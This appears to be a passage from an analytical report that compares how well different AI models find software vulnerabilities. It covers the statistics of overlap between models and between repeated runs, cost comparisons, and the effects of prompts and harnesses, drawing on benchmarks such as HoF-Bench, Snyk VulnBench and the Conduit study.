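False findings matter most when they are on only one model's list. Most of them probably are, because two models are less likely to make the same mistake than to find the same real flaw. The seven unanimous findings that Echo filtered out show that models sometimes share mistakes. But *PROBE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents find bugs that maintainers later fixed, found that the findings repeated in every run of GPT-5.6 Luna had higher precision than the findings of any single run.

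A later, bias-corrected version of Chao's formula works better with small counts. For three searches it is:

estimated total = *S* + (2/3) × *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1))

With Echo's full counts, the estimate is 121 + (2/3) × (100 × 99) / 42, or about 278. If half of the single-model findings are false, *f*₁ falls to 50 and *S* to 71, and the estimate drops to about 110, which is fewer than the 121 findings on Echo's list.

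| Single-model findings that are false | Real findings left | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 278 | 157 |
| 25% | 96 | 184 | 88 |
| 50% | 71 | 110 | 39 |
| 75% | 46 | 56 | 10 |

The unseen part is roughly proportional to the square of the number of singles, so removing half of the singles cuts it to a quarter. If the false findings were spread evenly, so that half of the doubles were also false, the estimate would be about 135.

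Missed duplicates also inflate the estimate. If Echo failed to merge five pairs of matching reports, the true counts would be 90, 25 and 1, and the estimate would fall from 278 to 219.

Even without the errors described above, the estimate would be imprecise. The logarithmic method that Chao recommends gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 210 to 400, which accounts only for chance.

### What Echo would need to publish

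The most useful addition would be a table with one row for each finding. Fewster (2015) describes this standard format, in which each animal has a row of ones and zeros showing when it was caught. For Echo, each row would give the project, which of the three models reported the flaw, and whether testing had confirmed it. The table could distinguish the projects without naming them and omit all details of the flaws, so Echo would not have to wait for the maintainers to release fixes before publishing it.

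SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* includes similar data for four models and two codebases. Its tables show which of 53 vulnerability categories each model caught, and only two were caught by all four. The numbers are not directly comparable with Echo's because they count unvalidated categories rather than individual flaws, and one model searched only one codebase.

Anyone could use such a table to calculate the length of each model's list and the overlap between each pair of models, separately for each project. This would account for differences in how many flaws each model reports and avoid pooling the projects. The test results would show how many of the findings reported by only one model are real, especially if Echo also tested the 66 that the models had rated Medium or Low. Adding a broad type for each flaw, such as a crash or a missing permission check, would show whether the models concentrate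 on different types.

Records of which code each model opened would help explain why a model missed a particular bug, but probably not how many bugs it found in total. In the Windows kernel test, the number of functions a model inspected had almost no correlation with the number of bugs it found (−0.04).

These calculations can't replace repeated runs. If Echo ran each model again on each project, it could compare the overlap between two runs of one model with the overlap between two different models. That would cost about another $355, plus the work of checking the new findings.

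## Repeated runs of the same model

Echo ran each model only once on each project, so its results can't show how much of the disagreement between models is variation that would also appear between runs of the same model. Other researchers have run the same model on the same code several times. Two of their tests, the Pillow scans and HoF-Bench, also allow a direct comparison between rerunning a model and switching to others. In both, switching turned up at most slightly more findings than rerunning.

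### Ten identical scans of an image library

A language model generates text partly at random. An early choice about which function to read can change the rest of a long search.

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) left the model very little room for such choices in *The History Is the Detector*. Their harness, built at IBM Research, turns past CVEs into rules about dangerous code. An ordinary program then lists every place where a rule might apply, and the model only has to judge each one. The researchers scanned Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini, giving it the same 8,115 places each time.

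Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but the findings often differed from run to run. Together the ten runs produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. A typical run contained 55% of the 243. Three runs together contained 76% on average, and five contained 86%. Wu and colleagues used a version of Chao's formula to estimate that repeating the scan would eventually produce about 302 distinct findings.

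In 98% of the cases where a run lacked one of the 243 findings, the model had looked at the code and judged it safe. The model received about six places in the code at a time, and its verdicts within a batch tended to change together. Of the findings the model had flagged more than once within a run, 73% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 16% of those it had flagged once.

The researchers then gave the same 8,115 places to other models. One run of GPT-5 mini contained 78% of the findings from both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 72% of those from GPT-5.6 Luna, and 79% of those from another run of GPT-5 mini. These percentages correspond to Jaccard indices of about 0.53 to 0.61 between GPT-5 mini and the other three models, and 0.65 between two of its own runs. The latter is within the range of 0.35 to 0.83 that *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* measured elsewhere. So most of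 the disagreement among these four models was of a kind that also appeared between runs of GPT-5 mini.

Chance can't explain every difference in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only 8 findings, while GPT-5 mini averaged 134 on the same code. Even if all 8 were on GPT-5 mini's list, the Jaccard index would be 0.06. Sonnet had a much higher threshold for reporting a flaw.

Nobody has confirmed the 243 findings. Results may also differ with a harness that lets the model search freely. When Wu and colleagues ran OpenAI's security harness on Pillow ten times, far fewer findings recurred.

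### HoF-Bench

HoF-Bench tests models on flaws known to be real. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, released it in July 2026 and named it after its Hall of Fame, a public list of vulnerabilities found by its system. The benchmark contains 95 of these CVEs from eight projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL, the download tool curl and the medical-records program OpenEMR. Each model receives a version of the code that still has the flaw.

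AISLE tested ten inexpensive models, five of them open-weight. It ran each model four times on each flaw with the same setup, then four more times with context that a model had generated beforehand about the code, for a total of 7,600 attempts. The harness specified which files to examine, but not what was wrong with them. Up to three rounds of review and a final arbiter then filtered the findings.

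A more powerful model judged whether each surviving finding described the CVE, without being told which model had written it. To match, a finding had to describe the same code path, root cause, attack conditions and impact as the CVE. A finding that identified the right function but the wrong cause did not count.

The best model found 65 of the 95 CVEs across its four runs. On average, a single run found 68% of what four runs found combined. In 62% of the cases where a model found a CVE, it missed that CVE in at least one of its four runs.

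The 62% makes the models sound more erratic than they were, because it leaves out the flaws that a model never found. There were 1,900 combinations of model, flaw and context setting, and the models succeeded at least once in 1,007 of them. The full picture is roughly this:

| Result over four runs | Combinations | Share | Share if every attempt had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found every time | 380 | 20% | 2% |
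| Found in some runs | 620 | 33% | 82% |
| Never found | 890 | 47% | 17% |

The last column assumes that every attempt succeeds with probability 0.36, which is about the average for a single run (0.68 × 1,007 / 1,900). Four runs would then find the flaw at least once in 83% of combinations (1 − 0.64⁴), but they actually did so in 53%. In about two-thirds of combinations, all four runs had the same result, usually a miss.

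### More runs or more models

In HoF-Bench, four runs of the best model found 65 CVEs, while one run of each of four different models would find an expected 68. If the best model was typical, its first run found about 44. Three more runs of it then added about 21, and three runs of other models would have added about 24, so rerunning the best model gave most of the benefit of using several models.

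The advantage of three CVEs is small enough that another sample of flaws might reverse it. A buyer also has to choose the models in advance. There are 210 ways to pick four models from ten, and a group of weak ones could easily do worse than the best model alone.

Using different models reduced the cost more than it increased the number of CVEs found. A combination of models found 70 CVEs for $66 (about $0.94 each), while four runs of the best model found 65 for $128 (about $1.97 each).

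Most of the money was spent on reviewing findings. Using three reviews and an arbiter instead of one review raised the number of successful combinations only from 974 to 1,007. But it also rejected 645 findings that simpler rules would have kept, and only 98 of those even partly matched a CVE. Skipping the extra reviews would save on model fees but leave people with more reports to read.

An earlier AISLE study, *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (Simecek, Čadek and Buran, 2026), found a much larger saving. It ran 50 models ten times each on 50 public CVEs and compared the cost of reaching at least an 80% probability of finding 45 or more of them. Repeating the strongest model cost $41, while a mixture of cheap models cost under $1.

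This comparison changes both the number of different models and the price of a run, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from diversity. The researchers also selected CVEs that models find on some runs and miss on others. Repeated runs matter more for these flaws than for ones that a model always finds or never finds.

### Why some misses repeat

The strongest model in *Silent Failures* found an average of 26.7 of the 50 CVEs per run. If it had a 53% chance of finding each CVE in every run, four runs would have been enough to reach the target. It probably needed many more because it had a very low chance of finding some of them.

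AISLE's analysis of HoF-Bench describes this with a model from educational testing, in which a student's chance of answering a question depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here *p* is the chance that a language model finds a particular flaw in one run:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *θ* − *δ*

The strength of the language model is *θ*, the difficulty of the flaw is *δ*, and *α* sets the average. In the simplest version, each run independently finds the flaw with probability *p*. In a second version, each pair of language model and flaw has its own probability, which varies around *p* and is the same for all four runs. The second version fitted the results much better.

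Each model may miss certain flaws more often than its overall strength and the flaws' general difficulty would predict. That would be some of the specialisation that Echo's single runs could not reveal. It would also explain why running three weaker models once each could add slightly more than rerunning the best one three times.

The parameter *κ* describes how much the chance of detection varies from flaw to flaw, with smaller values meaning more variation. *Silent Failures* estimated it at about 6.8. Suppose a model finds flaws of a certain kind half the time on average. If every such flaw had the same 50% chance of being found in each independent run, the model would miss a given flaw ten times in a row once in 1,024 cases. With *κ* at 6.8, that happens about once in 54. Ten clean scans by one model are therefore much weaker evidence that code is safe than they appear.

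Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found the same excess variation outside security, in mathematics competition problems and in tasks that require agents to use software tools. When the researchers accounted for it, the agents' ranking barely changed, but they found that the usual methods had substantially understated the uncertainty in the scores. A small gap between two scanners' scores may therefore mean less than the published error bars suggest.

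### Flaws that every model found, and flaws that none did

With added context, all ten models found the same 21 of the 95 CVEs and missed the same 11. Without it, those numbers were 22 and 16. The context therefore made little difference on the easy flaws, but it raised the number found by at least one model from 79 to 84.

Together, the ten models found 84 CVEs with context, but no single model found more than 65. The best model therefore missed at least 19 of the 84 in all four of its runs.

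A quarter of the 84 flaws in HoF-Bench were found by every model, although adding models normally makes unanimity rarer. In Echo, only 1 of the 121 findings was shared by all three models. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. HoF-Bench gave the models the right files, so they couldn't miss a flaw by looking in the wrong part of the project, and it gave them four attempts. Its list also contained only real flaws, whereas at least 13 of Echo's findings failed when tested.

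The flaws that no model found were mostly in programs written in C. With context, the models found these shares of the CVEs in each language:

| Language | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 71% | 100% |
| PHP | 50% | 73% |
| C | 16% | 62% |

Nine of the 11 CVEs that every model missed were in C code, including subtle errors in how curl keeps track of certificate checks. Every model found an SQL injection flaw in OpenEMR, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query.

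The kinds of flaw found in C programs don't fully explain the pattern. Among the 37 CVEs involving logins and permissions, an average of 8.1 models found each JavaScript flaw, compared with 5.8 for each PHP flaw and 3.0 for each C flaw. AISLE's researchers suggest that the JavaScript and PHP files usually show where untrusted input enters the program. The C flaws often depended on information built up over many function calls, some of them outside the supplied files. Flaws in larger source files were also harder to find.

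HoF-Bench covers only eight projects, so the effect of programming language is hard to separate from the effect of the kind of software. The C projects are infrastructure that experts have examined for decades, while the others are mainly web applications. All the JavaScript flaws come from one of these, the task-board program WeKan. Echo's libraries were in Java and JavaScript, but they were old and heavily examined, like the C projects, so HoF-Bench's high JavaScript scores may not apply to them.

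### Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) compared three Claude models with the static analyser that Snyk sells, which applies fixed rules to code without running it and reports the same findings every time. Two of the models were tested at two effort settings each. Each of the five combinations of model and setting searched ten small JavaScript programs five times. The reference list was the 44 findings that Snyk's analyser had reported.

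| Model and setting | Reference findings matched | Matched in all five runs | Extra findings | Extra findings seen in only one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 26 | 25 | 6 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 35 | 26 | 36 | 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 36 | 29 | 60 | 37 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high | 36 | 29 | 54 | 25 |

Across all rows, the models reported 134 of 158 matched findings (85%) in every run. Only 22 of the 161 extra findings appeared in every run, and 80 appeared just once. A developer who scanned the same code twice could therefore get quite different lists of extra problems to check.

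The scoring exaggerates this contrast. A report counted as a match if it named the right type of flaw, even if it gave the wrong line, but an extra finding counted as repeated only if the type, file and line all agreed. A model that reported the same extra problem on line 40 in one run and line 41 in the next would have produced two "one-off" findings.

The study also shows that a finding can appear in every run and still be wrong. One program has a function whose name suggests a database query, but it only prints the text it receives and returns an empty list. All 25 model runs reported an SQL injection there, although there was no database to attack. In another program, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk's tool had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real. Repeated findings were more often correct in the PROBE test, but here repetition could not distinguish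 the probably real flaw from the false one.

### A stable model can still miss most flaws

The program with the probable SQL injection, a to-do list called nightowl, was the largest of the ten. Claude Opus 4.6 at the high setting had an F1 score of 40.0% on it in all five runs. F1 combines the share of a model's reports that match the reference list with the share of the list that the model reports. In every run, the model missed all the path traversal findings, which are places where an attacker can use a crafted file name to reach files outside the intended folder. It also missed two of the three findings about resource limits each time. No other model scored higher on this program.

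Stability is the chance that a flaw found in one run will turn up in the next. Completeness is the share of all the flaws that a search finds. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Model A finds the same 40 in every run, while Model B has a 40% chance of finding each of the 100 in any run. Both find about 40 per run, but A is perfectly stable, while any two of B's runs share only about 16 flaws. After five runs, A has still found only 40. B has found about 92, because its chance of missing a given flaw all five times is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

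If a model lists different flaws each time it is run, and those flaws are real, another run is likely to find more. Once the lists stop changing, other flaws may still be there, but the searcher needs a different model, tool or set of instructions to find them.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at two Berlin universities in which six models were given four WordPress plugins, each with a known flaw. Each model ran three times on each plugin with each of five prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result all three times for 19 of the 20 pairs of plugin and prompt, always finding the flaw for nine pairs and never finding it for ten. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent for only 15 pairs, but it found the flaw at least once for 15 or more, compared with ten for Gemini.

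The open-weight model Qwen 3.5 found the known flaw in exactly 35% of the tests in each of the three rounds, but its answers varied between rounds for half of the pairs. It was finding the flaws in different tests each time, so a steady score is a poor measure of stability.

The models missed some flaws however many times they searched. None of the six found the flaw in the Responsive Lightbox plugin in a combined 90 attempts. The copy of Pillow that Wu and colleagues scanned contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later. The harness passed the model the code for only five of these. The model found four of the five over ten runs, but only one in a typical run. More runs could not have found the other 16, because the model never received the relevant code. For eight of those, the harness had no rule for that type of flaw.

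### Benchmarks from companies that sell scanners

Snyk's tool scores 100% on Snyk's benchmark because its own findings are the answer key. Tal and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, but their highlights still present the best model, at 75.4%, as 24.6 points behind the tool. The tool gave the same results on every run, but they were incomplete, since it missed the probable SQL injection in nightowl each time.

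AISLE's *Why Legacy SAST Scanners Leave You Exposed to AI-Armed Attackers* reports that the same tool found only 12.1% of the CVEs in HoF-Bench, while the best language model found 68%. AISLE urges companies to make AI systems, rather than tools like Snyk's, their main source of findings. It also mentions that curl's developers already ran several static analysers continuously. They had presumably fixed much of what such tools can detect, so AISLE's system was mostly left with flaws that static analysers miss.

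HoF-Bench includes only flaws that AISLE's system had found, so the 68% figure measures how well cheap models rediscover another AI system's finds, not what share of all flaws they would catch. The CVEs were also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Nobody has checked the judge model's decisions by hand, and several of the tested models come from the same maker as the judge.

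Every file in the benchmark has a flaw, so it can't measure false alarms. The models reported three or four distinct findings for each CVE they found, and nobody has checked whether the rest are real. AISLE has published the raw results, so others can examine the scoring.

The selection of flaws matters most in deciding whether to add more runs or more models. Flaws that one AI system has already found may be easier for other models to find than those it missed. If so, HoF-Bench would overstate how much models agree and could understate the value of adding a different model. Snyk's study can't resolve this question because all its models came from Anthropic.

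## Twenty-four model configurations on one codebase

The closest academic counterpart to Echo's test used eight times as many models and found much more agreement. Ganni Galea Curmi and Ben Wilde, of the investment firm Georgian, published it in October 2026 as *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* Their 24 set-ups found 265 confirmed vulnerabilities in one application. Just 38 of these (14.3%) were found by only one model, compared with 83% in Echo's test. Much of the gap comes from the larger number of models. The study also tested different harnesses, and one prompt change more than doubled the number of flaws a model found.

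### An application with unpublished flaws

The target was a gateway that passes requests from other programs to several AI providers. Galea Curmi and Wilde call it Conduit and withhold its real name because maintainers have not yet fixed all the flaws. As with Echo's projects, outsiders can't check the results.

Conduit's source code is public, so the models may have been trained on it. But nobody had published the flaws before the scans, so the models could not have recalled them from training, as they might have with the public CVEs in HoF-Bench.

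The largest group of flaws, 68 of the 265, let users get around the gateway's rules. Another 55 let an attacker make the gateway send requests to a server the attacker chose. Flaws like these are typical of a web service, whereas Echo searched libraries.

### DeepSec

All 24 set-ups used DeepSec, an open-source harness from the web-hosting company Vercel. It works in three stages:

1. **Scan.** An ordinary program searches the code for text patterns that often accompany flaws, such as a call that fetches a web address. In Conduit it picked out about 150 files.
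2. **Process.** The model investigates these files in batches and writes findings with severity ratings.
3. **Revalidate.** The same model rechecks each finding in a separate session and labels it true, false, already fixed or uncertain.

The first stage gives every model the same starting points, which should increase agreement in two ways. GLM-5.3 missed a flaw in Echo's npm package because it never opened the code, and that kind of miss should be rarer here. And if the scan passes over a file, all the models are likely to miss its flaws.

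Vercel's *Introducing deepsec* recommends the tool for applications and services and warns that libraries would probably need custom prompts and scanners. Running DeepSec unchanged on Echo's three libraries would therefore not be a fair repeat of either test.

The models had different tools. DeepSec uses a second program, the runner, to let a model read files and issue commands. OpenAI's models used Codex, Anthropic's used the Claude Agent SDK, and most of the open-weight models used a minimal runner called mini-SWE-agent. This is why Galea Curmi and Wilde refer to 24 "model–runner configurations". Some of the differences between models may be due to their runners or reasoning settings.

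Each configuration scanned Conduit twice, for 48 runs in all.

### From reports to root causes

A finding had to pass four checks to count as a confirmed vulnerability. The first was DeepSec's own revalidation, in which a model rechecks its own findings. For 12 of the models, Galea Curmi and Wilde also reviewed the 1,232 reports rejected at this step and found that 680 were real. Some of these duplicated problems that the model had kept elsewhere, so the models discarded 455 real problems and kept 3,979, counting each run separately. GPT-5.6 Sol lost about 2% of its real findings this way, and one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 23%. A flaw may therefore be missing from a model's list because the model found it and then rejected it.

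The second check matched reports to root causes, counting problems that share one fix as one flaw. For example, one flaw in Conduit let a caller redirect the gateway's outgoing requests, along with the credentials attached to them, to another server. An outdated route skipped the check on the destination, the check covered only one spelling of a setting, and nothing stopped an approved server from redirecting the request elsewhere. If three models each reported a different gap, counting the gaps separately would give three flaws with one finder each. The study traces all three gaps to one root cause, the lack of a single reliable check on where requests finally go, so it counts one flaw and would credit all three models with finding it.

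A model from a different family then reviewed the source code, and finally a proof of concept had to demonstrate the flaw on a local copy. This left 776 confirmed problems, 265 of them vulnerabilities and 511 ordinary bugs. A crash counted as a vulnerability if an attacker's input could cause it, and as a bug if only a badly written internal settings file could.

These checks are stricter than Echo's, but they don't show whether each flaw matters in practice. A company may run the gateway behind a firewall that blocks the attack, or knowingly accept the risk. The models rated 91 of the 265 flaws High or Critical, and maintainers' feedback suggests such ratings are usually too high.

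### What the models found

The table shows seven of the 24 configurations, including the strongest and the two weakest:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Either run | Jaccard index of the two runs | False reports | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 160 | 0.51 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 130 | 0.62 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 108 | 84 | 130 | 0.48 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
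| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101 | 89 | 120 | 0.58 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 105 | 0.46 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 23 | 0.83 | 20.8% | $0.01 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 | 10 | 17 | 0.35 | 34.0% | $0.39 |

A report counts as false if it passed the model's own review but later checks rejected it or could not confirm it. The costs do not include those later checks.

GLM-5.3 found the most flaws, 160 of the 265 (60.4%). Even with two attempts, it missed 105 flaws that at least one other model found.

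The Jaccard indices for two runs of the same model range from 0.35 to 0.83, but both extremes come from the weakest models, whose lists are short. The other 22 configurations fall between 0.41 and 0.62. On average, a second run made a model's list about a third longer, but Gemma-4-31B's second run repeated all 19 flaws from its first and added only four, though it had missed more than 90% of the total.

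The models disagreed more about ordinary bugs than about vulnerabilities. Of the 511 bugs, 181 (35%) were found by only one model, compared with 14.3% of the vulnerabilities. The scan looks for signs of security flaws, and DeepSec's prompt lists their types, so the models had less guidance about what other bugs to look for.

### Why 14.3% and 83% are not comparable

To count as a single-model finding, a flaw had to be missed by two other models in Echo's test but by 23 in Conduit. The 24 lists have 2,220 entries in total for 265 flaws, so the average flaw was on more than eight lists.

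Given that average, 38 single-model flaws is a lot. If every flaw had been equally easy to find and the models had searched independently, the expected number would be less than one. Conduit must contain some flaws that almost every model misses and others that many models find. Models can therefore differ quite strongly even when the percentage is as low as 14.3%.

Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran each model twice and counted a flaw as found if it turned up in either run, while Echo's models had one run each. A single run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that a model found in two. With one run each, some flaws that two models shared would have been found by only one of them, and others by neither.

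Duplicate reports can also widen the gap between the figures. Galea Curmi and Wilde call matching reports the hardest part of scaling up their study. When they reviewed the reports that models had rejected, 84 groups at first looked like new problems. An audit reduced these to 27, because most of the others repeated problems already on the list. Echo also merged repeated reports, but Mitchell and the company's release don't explain the rule it used. If that rule was less thorough, more than one model reported some of Echo's 100 single-model findings.

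The last difference is what counted as a flaw. All 265 of Conduit's findings had passed the full set of checks. Echo's 121 include 13 that failed when tested and 66 rated Medium or Low, for which Echo describes no exploit tests. False findings are more likely to be on only one model's list. If half of Echo's 100 single-model findings were false and all 21 shared ones were real, the single-model share would fall from 83% to 70%. Tal and colleagues saw a similar effect between runs of the same model, where findings outside their reference list recurred far less often than those on it.

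### Three models at a time

The fairest comparison would count the overlap between the lists of flaws from three of the 24 models. The study's tables give the length of each list but not the flaws on it, so we can work out limits on the overlap but not the exact count.

Two of Echo's three models, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in both tests. The third, Mythos 5.1, did not scan Conduit, so Claude Opus 5 is a rough substitute. Over two runs, these three models found 160, 120 and 105 flaws. Only 265 distinct flaws are known, so at least 120 of the 385 findings are repeats. The share of flaws found by only one model would be highest if the three models together found all 265 and every repeat fell on 60 flaws that all three found. In that unlikely case, 205 flaws, or 77%, would have been found by one model, which is still below Echo's 83%. The other 23% would have been found by all three,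 compared with less than 1% in Echo's test.

Those lists come from two runs each. An average single run found about 70 flaws. The overlap between single runs, averaged across all pairs of models, is lowest when the finds are spread as evenly as possible over the flaws. Even then, two runs would share about 19 flaws on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.16, compared with about 0.09 for Echo's models. Among three single runs, the share of flaws found by only one could not average much more than 70%.

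The true overlap in Conduit was probably well above these minimums, because some flaws are much easier to find than others, so finds are not spread evenly. The number of models and runs therefore can't explain the whole gap between the two tests. Looser merging or confirmation at Echo could explain the rest, and so could the difference in targets. Researchers have searched Echo's libraries for years and have presumably removed many of the flaws that any competent searcher would find, while Conduit may still have had plenty of them.

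### Changing the prompt and adding a map of the code

In a second experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde kept the models the same and changed what DeepSec gave them. They used four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the cheaper Composer-2.5, the open-weight GLM-5.1, and the small open-weight Gemma-4-31B.

The minimal prompt is a few sentences telling the model to review the code for vulnerabilities. DeepSec's normal prompt is much longer. It tells the model to think like an attacker, lists about 27 types of flaw, and explains which defences make a suspicious line harmless. A third version adds a map of the program, built by the code-analysis tool CodeQL. The map shows which functions call which, where outside input enters, and where the program does something risky such as running a command.

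The main result compares the first version with the third, using a score that weights each flaw by severity, from 5 points for Critical to 2 for Low. The score rose by 86% for Gemma-4-31B, 36% for GLM-5.1 and 20% for Composer-2.5, but by only 2% for GPT-5.5. One explanation is that a strong model can trace the path of input through a program without help, while a weaker one stops too early or loses track of it.

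This comparison changes the prompt and the map together. The average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run separates them:

| Model | Minimal prompt | Normal prompt | Normal prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The longer prompt helped every model. Adding the map of the code to that prompt helped only Gemma-4-31B, and GLM-5.1 found far fewer flaws with the map than without it. The headline percentages are therefore poor evidence for giving models the map.

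The numbers are also noisy because each version had only two runs. GLM-5.1 found 29 flaws with the map in one run and 55 in the other. The runs may also have differed in other ways, because the normal-prompt runs came from the main benchmark and cost much more for some models. For GLM-5.1 they cost about $71 each, compared with $24 with the map, perhaps because the model did more work in them.

The benefit of the longer prompt also did not shrink steadily as models got stronger. It raised GLM-5.1's count by 134% but Gemma-4-31B's by 62%, although Gemma is the weaker model. *It's Not the Capability* reports a similar result outside security: in 432 runs on synthetic tasks, stronger models did not consistently need less structure from their harness.

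The map did slightly better in a separate test on 21 known flaws in C and C++ programs. Each of the four models found one or two more flaws with it, but this could easily be chance.

### What a shared harness can hide

Echo gave all three models the same harness, but which model does better can depend on the harness. GPT-5.5 found more of Conduit's flaws than Composer-2.5 with the minimal prompt, but fewer with the normal prompt.

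The harness also limits how much two models' lists can overlap. With the minimal prompt, GLM-5.1 found about 30 flaws per run and GPT-5.5 found 80. Even if all of GLM-5.1's flaws had been on GPT-5.5's list, the Jaccard index would have been only 0.38. With the normal prompt, the lists were similar in length and the index could have reached 0.83. Low agreement in a shared harness may therefore mean only that one of the models finds few flaws with that harness.

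A different harness can change which flaws a model finds even when the total stays the same. When given a map of function calls, models reported fewer passwords and keys written to log files, which are easy to spot, and more flaws that let attackers redirect requests.

So Echo's result shows how three models differed under one set of instructions. It doesn't show how much their findings would have overlapped if an expert had adapted the harness to each model. Better harnesses could raise the overlap by helping every model find the easier flaws, or lower it by helping each model find rare ones that the others miss.

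People disagree about how far a harness can make up for a weaker model. Niels Provos argues in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* that finding vulnerabilities is "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". PentesterLab (2026) describes a supporting case in which a local model found a flaw every time, while frontier models found it only sometimes. The local model's harness went through the code file by file, and almost any model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file.

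The Conduit results support a weaker version of the claim. GLM-5.1 found nearly as many flaws with the normal prompt as GPT-5.5 did with the minimal one. But Gemma-4-31B never averaged more than 25.5 in any of the eight versions tested, less than a third of GPT-5.5's total with the minimal prompt. Strong models may also gain more from a harness than GPT-5.5's 2% suggests. SC Magazine UK reports that in Semgrep's test of access-control flaws, the highest scores came from models in Semgrep's custom harness.

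### A laptop model against larger ones

In June 2026 the security company SRLabs tested whether a small model could review code that clients don't want to send to an outside company. It ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a Mac laptop. The model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. SRLabs compared it with Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 on a financial dashboard and a voting application, and with another small model, Gemma4, on the dashboard only.

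| Model | Findings in the financial dashboard | Findings in the voting application |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, on a laptop | 49 | 34 |
| GLM-5 | 49 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 26 |
| Gemma4, on a laptop | 17 | not tested |

These are raw findings, so a high count could partly reflect false alarms. A larger Claude model had also helped Qwen by dividing the review into small steps, using file names and other descriptions of the program but not its source code. Qwen then received exact file paths, specific searches to run, and the output of ordinary security tools.

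Splitting one long prompt into several helped the large models most. When SRLabs did this, Claude's findings on the dashboard rose from 22 to 43 and GLM-5's from 28 to 54 (49 without duplicates), while Gemma4's rose only from 12 to 17. The main pattern in Conduit was the opposite, with the weakest model gaining most and the strongest hardly at all. The two tests changed different parts of the harness and only one confirmed its findings, so it isn't safe to assume that either pattern holds for other harnesses.

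Splitting the work can also make a model miss a flaw. Qwen failed to trace how bank identifiers ended up in a log because one step contained the relevant file and another contained the instruction to check logging.

SRLabs then had two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, each write a set of prompts for Qwen, a small model, to use on the same code. The two sets produced noticeably different lists of flaws. With Fable 5's narrower prompts, Qwen found difficult flaws that SRLabs already knew about. With Opus 4.8's broader prompts, it missed some of those but found serious problems that it had not found with the other set, including a way to stuff the ballot without logging in.

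## Whether other models find the flaws that Claude Mythos found

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described in detail a few flaws that the model had found and maintainers had already fixed. That month, three security companies tried to find some of the same flaws with other models. Based on two of these tests, The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that small open models could reproduce most of the analysis Anthropic had shown. The third company, Semgrep, reported that neither open models nor the leading commercial ones could find two of the flaws without very revealing hints. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the companies gave their models very different amounts of help.

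All three tests included the same two flaws. One was in FreeBSD, an operating system, which copied data from a network message into a 128-byte space without checking that it fitted, much as the photo program did with its captions. The other was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, in which comparisons give wrong answers for numbers about two billion apart, an effect called wraparound. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a former penetration tester's review of the dispute, reports that Anthropic called the FreeBSD flaw "relatively straightforward" and the OpenBSD one "quite subtle".

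### How much each company told the models

AISLE gave its models the most help. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes how the company extracted the function containing each flaw and sent it to eight inexpensive models in a single message. For FreeBSD, AISLE also told the models that the data came from the network. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. For OpenBSD, AISLE asked the models to consider wraparound. Only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole flaw, and Kimi K2 got most of it. Qwen3 32B, which had found the FreeBSD flaw, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

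Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 worked as agents. Vidoc chose the file, the model split it into parts, and a separate agent searched each part. The agents could also read other files. The FreeBSD file had 42 parts, with the flaw in part 30. Each model had three runs at each flaw:

| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
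|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | found in all 3 | found in all 3 |
| Botan (cryptography) | found in all 3 | found in all 3 |
| OpenBSD | found in all 3 | never found |
| FFmpeg (video) | partly | partly |
| wolfSSL (cryptography) | partly | partly |

A model can "partly" find a flaw and still be quite far from identifying it. In the best wolfSSL run, the model noticed a missing check in the right place but misunderstood what the check should have prevented, so a maintainer who followed its report might have fixed the wrong thing.

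Semgrep gave its models the least help. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it showed five models a whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability in it, eight times for each of two flaws. No answer described either flaw completely. Semgrep then repeated the test with only the function that contained the flaw.

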